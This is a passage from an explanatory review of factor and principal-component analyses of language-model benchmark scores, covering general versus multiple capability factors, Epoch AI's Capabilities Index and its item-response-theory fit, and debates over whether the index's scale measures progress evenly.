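A comparison with human preferences gives some reason to doubt the eight skill scores. Across 13 models, their average had a correlation of 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, while the plain average of the benchmark scores had a correlation of about 0.86. One possible reason is that averaging the skills gives a factor with weak loadings the same weight as one that nine benchmarks support.

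In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) used more models but fewer benchmarks. They took scores from the company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten current tests of science, mathematics, coding and other skills. Parallel analysis gave one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for the science test GPQA Diamond. They do not report repeating the analysis with some of the models or benchmarks left out.

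One factor is a plausible summary of these ten benchmarks. But as the coding and reading example shows, parallel analysis could return one factor even if a real second factor explained 12% of the variance.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tasks. The data come from Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks into a single score. The PCA uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half the variance, and all its listed weights are positive. In a parallel analysis, the second component is borderline and the rest are consistent with noise.

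The second component has positive weights on tasks where a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". The author thinks this pattern matches Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

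That match makes the component more believable than its size alone would. But the pattern was noticed only after the results were in, and the five Claude models are successive versions of one product line. Epoch AI doesn't report a refit without them. If a similar contrast between computer tasks and mathematics appeared among the remaining models, the component would probably reflect something about the tasks. Otherwise, it may mostly reflect the difference between two companies.

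The five main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Models and benchmarks | Stopping rule | Factors | Check on the factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 and 27 | Hull method | 3 | Bayesian refit of the same table |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 and 12 | Parallel analysis, then a bifactor model | 1 general, 1 narrower | Samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 and 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 | Removing 30% of models or one benchmark |
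| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 and 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | None reported |
| Epoch AI | Number of models not given; up to 39 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | 1 large, 1 borderline | None reported |

### Why the counts differ

A factor can appear only if several benchmarks in the table depend on it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM includes a grammar test and three tests that directly measure how well a model predicts text. The ten benchmarks in the 2026 analysis include no such tests, so they couldn't have produced that factor. Burnell and colleagues similarly suggest that HELM's many tasks may measure only three abilities.

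The strength of the general factor also depends on how widely the models range in ability. Suppose each of ten benchmark scores is the sum of general ability, with a variance of 3, and a factor specific to that benchmark, with a variance of 1. Every pair of benchmarks then has a correlation of 0.75, and the leading component explains 77.5% of the variance. Among models whose general ability has half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.43 and the share to 49%, even though the benchmarks are the same. A table that mixes tiny models with the best available ones will therefore tend to show a stronger general factor than a table of close competitors.

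Models from the same family aren't independent observations, because they often share training data, methods or even weights. The 60 models in *From Benchmarks to Skills* come from 24 families, an average of 2.5 per family. If scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8, the 60 models give estimates of variances and covariances about as precise as those from 31 independent models. Using 31 random rows instead of 60 in a parallel analysis would raise the largest random eigenvalue from a little over 3 to about 4.5. Leaving out a whole family at a time is a better test than removing models at random, which keeps at least one member of most families in the sample.

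Filling in missing scores can create false structure. Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. If those models usually come from the same developer, the filled-in scores make each developer's models look more alike than they are, which could strengthen a component such as Claudiness. A threshold based on random tables without gaps doesn't account for this and may be too low. An analyst can correct the threshold by deleting the same entries from the random tables and filling them in the same way.

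Finally, chance has a larger effect in small tables. With 29 rows and 27 columns of random numbers, the leading component explains about 13% of the variance, even though there are no underlying factors. With 591 rows and 12 columns, it explains only about 11%, barely more than the 8.3% that each component would explain with infinitely many rows. But adding models doesn't necessarily make the count better. With thousands of rows, parallel analysis can detect factors too small to matter, which may be why it found a second factor on the Open LLM Leaderboard that explained only 3% of the variance.

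### Tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness

Burnell and colleagues' study is one of two that include safety-related tests. Its table includes BBQ, which tests for social bias in answers to questions, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and CivilComments, which tests whether it can recognise toxic comments. All three load strongly on the reasoning factor, at 1.01, 1.03 and 0.83. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors are correlated.) Burnell and colleagues suggest that BBQ and TruthfulQA require a model to work out the right answer instead of relying on stored associations. But the two InstructGPT models that dominate this factor were also trained on human feedback, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the factor reflects better reasoning or more careful answers.

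In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, BBQ loads mainly on a factor for judging whether one sentence follows from another, with a loading of 0.73. CivilComments has the highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor, but that loading is 0.38, so the factor accounts for only 14% of the variance in CivilComments scores. The next highest positive loading on this factor is 0.33, for the general knowledge test MMLU. Another factor, which the researchers named truthful instruction generation, has no listed loading above 0.33.

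Neither study provides sound evidence for a separate factor of safe or ethical behaviour.

### One general factor or several?

Part of this dispute comes from the rotation problem. In the example of five coding and five reading benchmarks, a general ability plus a tilt towards one subject fits the scores exactly as well as two separate skills correlated at 0.75.

The published results overlap in the same way. Burnell and colleagues conclude that language models have several distinct abilities, but their 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, so a single component would explain at least 58% of the variance. The same calculation for Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests gives at least 75%, which is no lower than the figure in the 2026 analysis. Ilić and Gignac's own figure of 65.6% is smaller mainly because their bifactor model assigns some of the shared variance to other factors. *From Benchmarks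 to Skills* uses uncorrelated factors and recommends a rotation such as varimax. Such a rotation tends to divide a general factor among the skills, so the absence of a general factor from the paper's list of eight isn't evidence against one.

All of these tables therefore contain a large general component, but its cause is less clear. Epoch AI's author describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional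 at advanced mathematics.

Model size is another possible cause. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, so size accounts for about 29% of its variance if the relationship is linear. Gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters.

The Epoch AI author suggests testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained for, to see whether the scores still follow the general component. Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to this with tests adapted from neuropsychology. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, which fits the deep view. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for this second correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68,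 so the puzzles may be largely separate from general ability or fairly closely related to it.

Training a model on one skill and measuring whether the others improve would give more direct evidence. Burnell and colleagues' table allows a rough version of this test, because it includes GPT-3 models and InstructGPT models, which are the same sizes but had further training to follow instructions. At the smallest size, the language-modelling score was −0.51 for GPT-3 and −4.00 for InstructGPT, while reasoning was almost the same. At the largest size, the InstructGPT versions scored more than three standard deviations higher on reasoning and slightly higher on language modelling. The further training seems to have affected the two abilities separately, and differently at different sizes, which would be hard to explain if a single ability determined all the scores.

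## Can one capability scale summarise many benchmarks?

All the benchmark tables in the last section contain a large general component, which suggests giving each model a single number, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading principal component wouldn't work well as that number because benchmarks saturate, usually within one to three years by Epoch AI's estimate. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores no longer distinguish between them. Developers then move on to harder tests, so old and new models have few scores in common.

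### A factor model with a curve

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, can compare students who took different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability c has an expected score of

1/(1 + exp(−a(c − b)))

on a benchmark with difficulty b and slope a.

With a = 0.2, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 88% when its capability is ten points higher, 98.2% at twenty points higher and 99.8% at thirty. The first ten points add 38 percentage points to the score, while the last ten add only 1.6, or about four questions on a 250-question test. Luck could easily hide a difference that small.

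A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of models it can separate. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

Solving the formula for the logarithm of the odds gives

log(score/(1 − score)) = ac − ab.

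This is a linear model with one factor, c, whose loading on the benchmark is a, followed by a nonlinear curve that converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The rotation problem becomes one of choosing the scale's zero and unit. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope.

Saturation is easy to see in Epoch AI's results for three mathematics tests, from a fit in late 2025:

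| Model | Index | GSM8K (school problems) | OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (very hard problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 100.6 | 21% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 140.5 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 150.0 | – | 87% | 25% |

### Fitting the index to a table full of gaps

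*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, describes how to compare models that share no benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks have a slope of 0.2. Model A is tested only on the easy one and scores 50%, while model C is tested only on the hard one and also scores 50%. Model B is tested on both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. B is ten points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and ten below the hard one's, so the difficulties are 20 points apart, and C is 20 points more capable than A.

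In practice the slopes are also unknown, so the method needs many such links. The late-2025 data had 1,123 scores for 147 models and 39 benchmarks, which covered only about 20% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI's current procedure works as follows.

1. Keep models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Scores close to 0 or 100% say little about capability.
2. Allow almost any capability or difficulty in advance. Slopes start from a common distribution, whose width the data determine.
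3. Treat each score as the expected score plus noise. Every benchmark has its own noise level, and the noise shrinks as the expected score approaches 0 or 100%.
4. Draw thousands of sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are plausible given the scores.
5. Rescale each set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
6. Report each model's average over the sets as its index value, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a 90% interval.

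Here are some of the values for models released by early August 2026:

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none (anchor) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
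| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |

The last three models are too close to rank with confidence. Overlapping intervals aren't enough to show this, because part of the uncertainty is about how far the newest models are from the anchors, which shifts all three scores together. Counting how often one model beats another in the sets from step 4 would be a better check.

The index also changes when new data arrive. Epoch AI describes the changes as slight, but Kimi K2's score rose from 134.9 in the late-2025 fit to 140.6 in the 2026 fit, which is about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. New scores and changes in method may both have contributed.

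### Correlations between models from different years

Epoch AI cites rank correlations among 15 benchmarks to support summarising capability with one number. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, we would expect a wider gap.

Some of these correlations are calculated from as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single value, but it can still be too high if all the pairs have the same bias.

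Epoch AI warns that release dates cause such a bias, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's time-horizon results, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024.

Pooling models from different release dates can make two skills look more strongly correlated if both improve over time, which is the stationarity problem in evaluation data. Suppose two skills have a correlation of 0.3 among models released at the same time, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. If both skills also rise by 14 points a year, their correlation is 0.58 among models spread evenly over one year and 0.90 over three years. An analyst could then predict one skill from the other quite well just by telling old models from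 new ones, so a test of the index's predictions should include a baseline that uses only the release date.

### Controlling for model size

Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how far model size accounts for the correlations between benchmark scores. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. The data cover 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted by a curve based on parameter count. Size therefore explains part of the general factor in these data but leaves a good deal unexplained.

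He then fitted four models with five factors each. Two used the raw scores, and two used log-odds, as in item response theory, after allowing for random guessing. One model in each pair also let model size influence the factors.

| Scores | Size included | Misfit (RMSEA) | Shares of the shared variance for the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Unchanged | Yes | 0.089 | – |
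| Log-odds | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Log-odds | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns says his preferred model, in the last row, removes a dominant factor that mostly stood for size. But that factor is also missing from the third row, which doesn't include size. The change to log-odds, possibly together with a different rotation, must have removed it. All three large factors in the last row also still correlate with size. Including size did improve two criteria that balance fit against the number of parameters, but this mainly confirms that size helps to predict scores.

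How the analyst transforms the scores matters for any single scale, because the same 4,395 models appear to have either one dominant ability or two of similar importance, depending on the transformation.

### Predicting scores on an unseen test

Kearns also tested whether the factors could predict scores on a subtask that wasn't used to estimate them. For each subtask, he estimated the factors from the other 18, fitted the relationship between those factors and the missing subtask using the 80% of models that did worst on it, and predicted the scores of the best 20%. This resembles predicting the scores of future models from those of current ones. For comparison, he ran the same test with model size alone and with the principal components that Ruan and colleagues had used.

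| Method | Mean squared error on the best models |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Five principal components | 1.473 |
| Five factors, with size | 1.156 |

A model's scores on other tests clearly predict its performance much better than its size does. It is less certain that factors predict better than principal components. The factor model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but about 70% of its average advantage comes from a single subtask, about when a person could have done something. A significance test of the difference gave p = 0.637, but it treated the two sets of errors as independent even though they come from the same subtasks. A paired test on the published errors gives p of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

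Because both methods used five dimensions, the experiment doesn't show whether one would have been enough. The late-2025 index values suggest that one number doesn't capture every difference in capability between models. Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking both had an index of 138.07, but Grok 3 scored 56% on OTIS Mock AIME and Claude scored 36%. This fits the earlier finding that Claude models do relatively better on computer tasks than on hard mathematics. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

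### A refit with four scales and human baselines

In 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI rebuilt the index with four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four positive loadings, one per ability, and the sum of a model's abilities weighted by these loadings goes through the same kind of curve. They also added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. One scale can't fit both these groups and the models, because most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on the science test GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern.

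Only 6% of the table had scores, and fitting the four abilities to the data alone gave different axes on different runs. The researchers therefore added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, which the researchers named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Four of the runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

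Every model since 2023, including the best, scored above every human group on the science axis, so this axis probably measures breadth of knowledge more than the ability to do research. On fluid intelligence, the best models probably scored higher than average adults but lower than experts. Humans led on legacy question answering, but this means little because nobody had run its main benchmarks on models newer than mid-2024.

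The four-scale version predicted left-out scores far better than a single scale. Its advantage was about 1,000, with an uncertainty of 33, presumably measured in summed log probability. The extra assumptions contributed only about 107 of this, so most of the improvement came from the additional scales.

That comparison probably exaggerates what one scale loses when describing only AI models, because the data included people and the puzzles that people find easy. It was also a fairly easy test of prediction, because the table lists the same model at several levels of effort. The researchers propose a harder test as future work, which would leave out all models after a certain date.

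### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) disputes this, arguing that the size of each step comes from the curve the analyst assumed.

With the logistic curve, the earlier model's rise from 50% to 88% is a gain of 10 capability points, and its rise from 88% to 99.8% is a gain of 20. The cumulative normal curve also rises from 0 to 1 and looks very similar, but if we use it and keep the first gain at 10 points, the second is only about 14. The two curves might fit a set of real scores equally well.

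The effect on the index as a whole is smaller, because other benchmarks usually measure the same models nearer the middle of their curves. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concedes that a different curve would give broadly similar results, and reports a correlation of about 0.97 between the index and the models' rank order.

Its more serious objection concerns the choice of benchmarks. Test developers aim for problems that distinguish between current models, so the tests change along with the models. Suppose models steadily gain 6 points a year in knowledge and 18 in reasoning. A collection of benchmarks that weights the two equally shows a gain of 12 points a year. If new tests raise the weight of reasoning to three-quarters, the rate rises to 15, even though the models are improving no faster in either area.

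Something like this may have happened in 2024, when the index began to rise faster. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks' curves are about 1.5 times as steep on average. The logistic model can correct for different slopes only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. If we assume only that more capable models score higher, the data determine the models' order but not the distances between them.

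Epoch AI checked four measures for an acceleration in 2024 and found a clear one in several of them. It appears in a group of mathematics tests and in METR's time horizon, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark that covers the periods before and after. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the mathematics group and the time horizon also combine older tests with newer, steeper ones, so they may share the index's bias. Epoch AI acknowledges that few benchmarks cover enough releases, and that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

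### What predictions can and can't settle

Accurate predictions of benchmark scores would support using the index, but they can't show that a one-point gain means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. We could double the length of the scale above 150 and adjust every benchmark's curve to match. All predicted scores would stay the same, but progress since GPT-5 would look twice as fast.

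The index is useful in practice even if a ten-point gain doesn't mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. It can compare models that share no tests, and it depends less on any one benchmark that a developer may have trained for. Epoch AI also adds its own test results and those of independent leaderboards to the developers' figures, which reduces the effect of selective reporting.

The index's precision still limits what it can predict about the newest models. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 and a difficulty of 162.5, the same as Claude Fable 5's index, the model's 90% interval corresponds to expected scores from about 35% to 66%. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because errors in the distance from the anchors affect both hard benchmarks and strong models. But noise in the score and any skills the index leaves out add to it.

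Some evidence suggests that the index relates to results outside ordinary benchmark scores. When Epoch AI launched it, METR's tests were not among its inputs, yet a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 later scored five points above Opus 4.5. The rule would predict a rise from 293 minutes to 586, and METR measured 719. This is fairly close for a rough rule, but it is only one pair of models, and the index may since have started to use METR's results.

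The size of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 depends on the units. Measured in minutes, it was larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. On the index, it was five points, about a third of a year's progress at the recent rate.

Forecasts from a trend depend on these units, since a straight line on one scale becomes a curve on another. So far the index has stayed close to a straight line over time. A line through the values for o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 reaches 162.4 on the day Claude Fable 5 came out, and that model's index is 162.5. However, all three values come from a fit that included the later data, so this isn't a real forecast. The trend could also be straight because test developers keep adding benchmarks that suit the latest models. To check this, researchers could run a fixed set of unsaturated tests on old and new models and see whether the scores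 follow the same trend.
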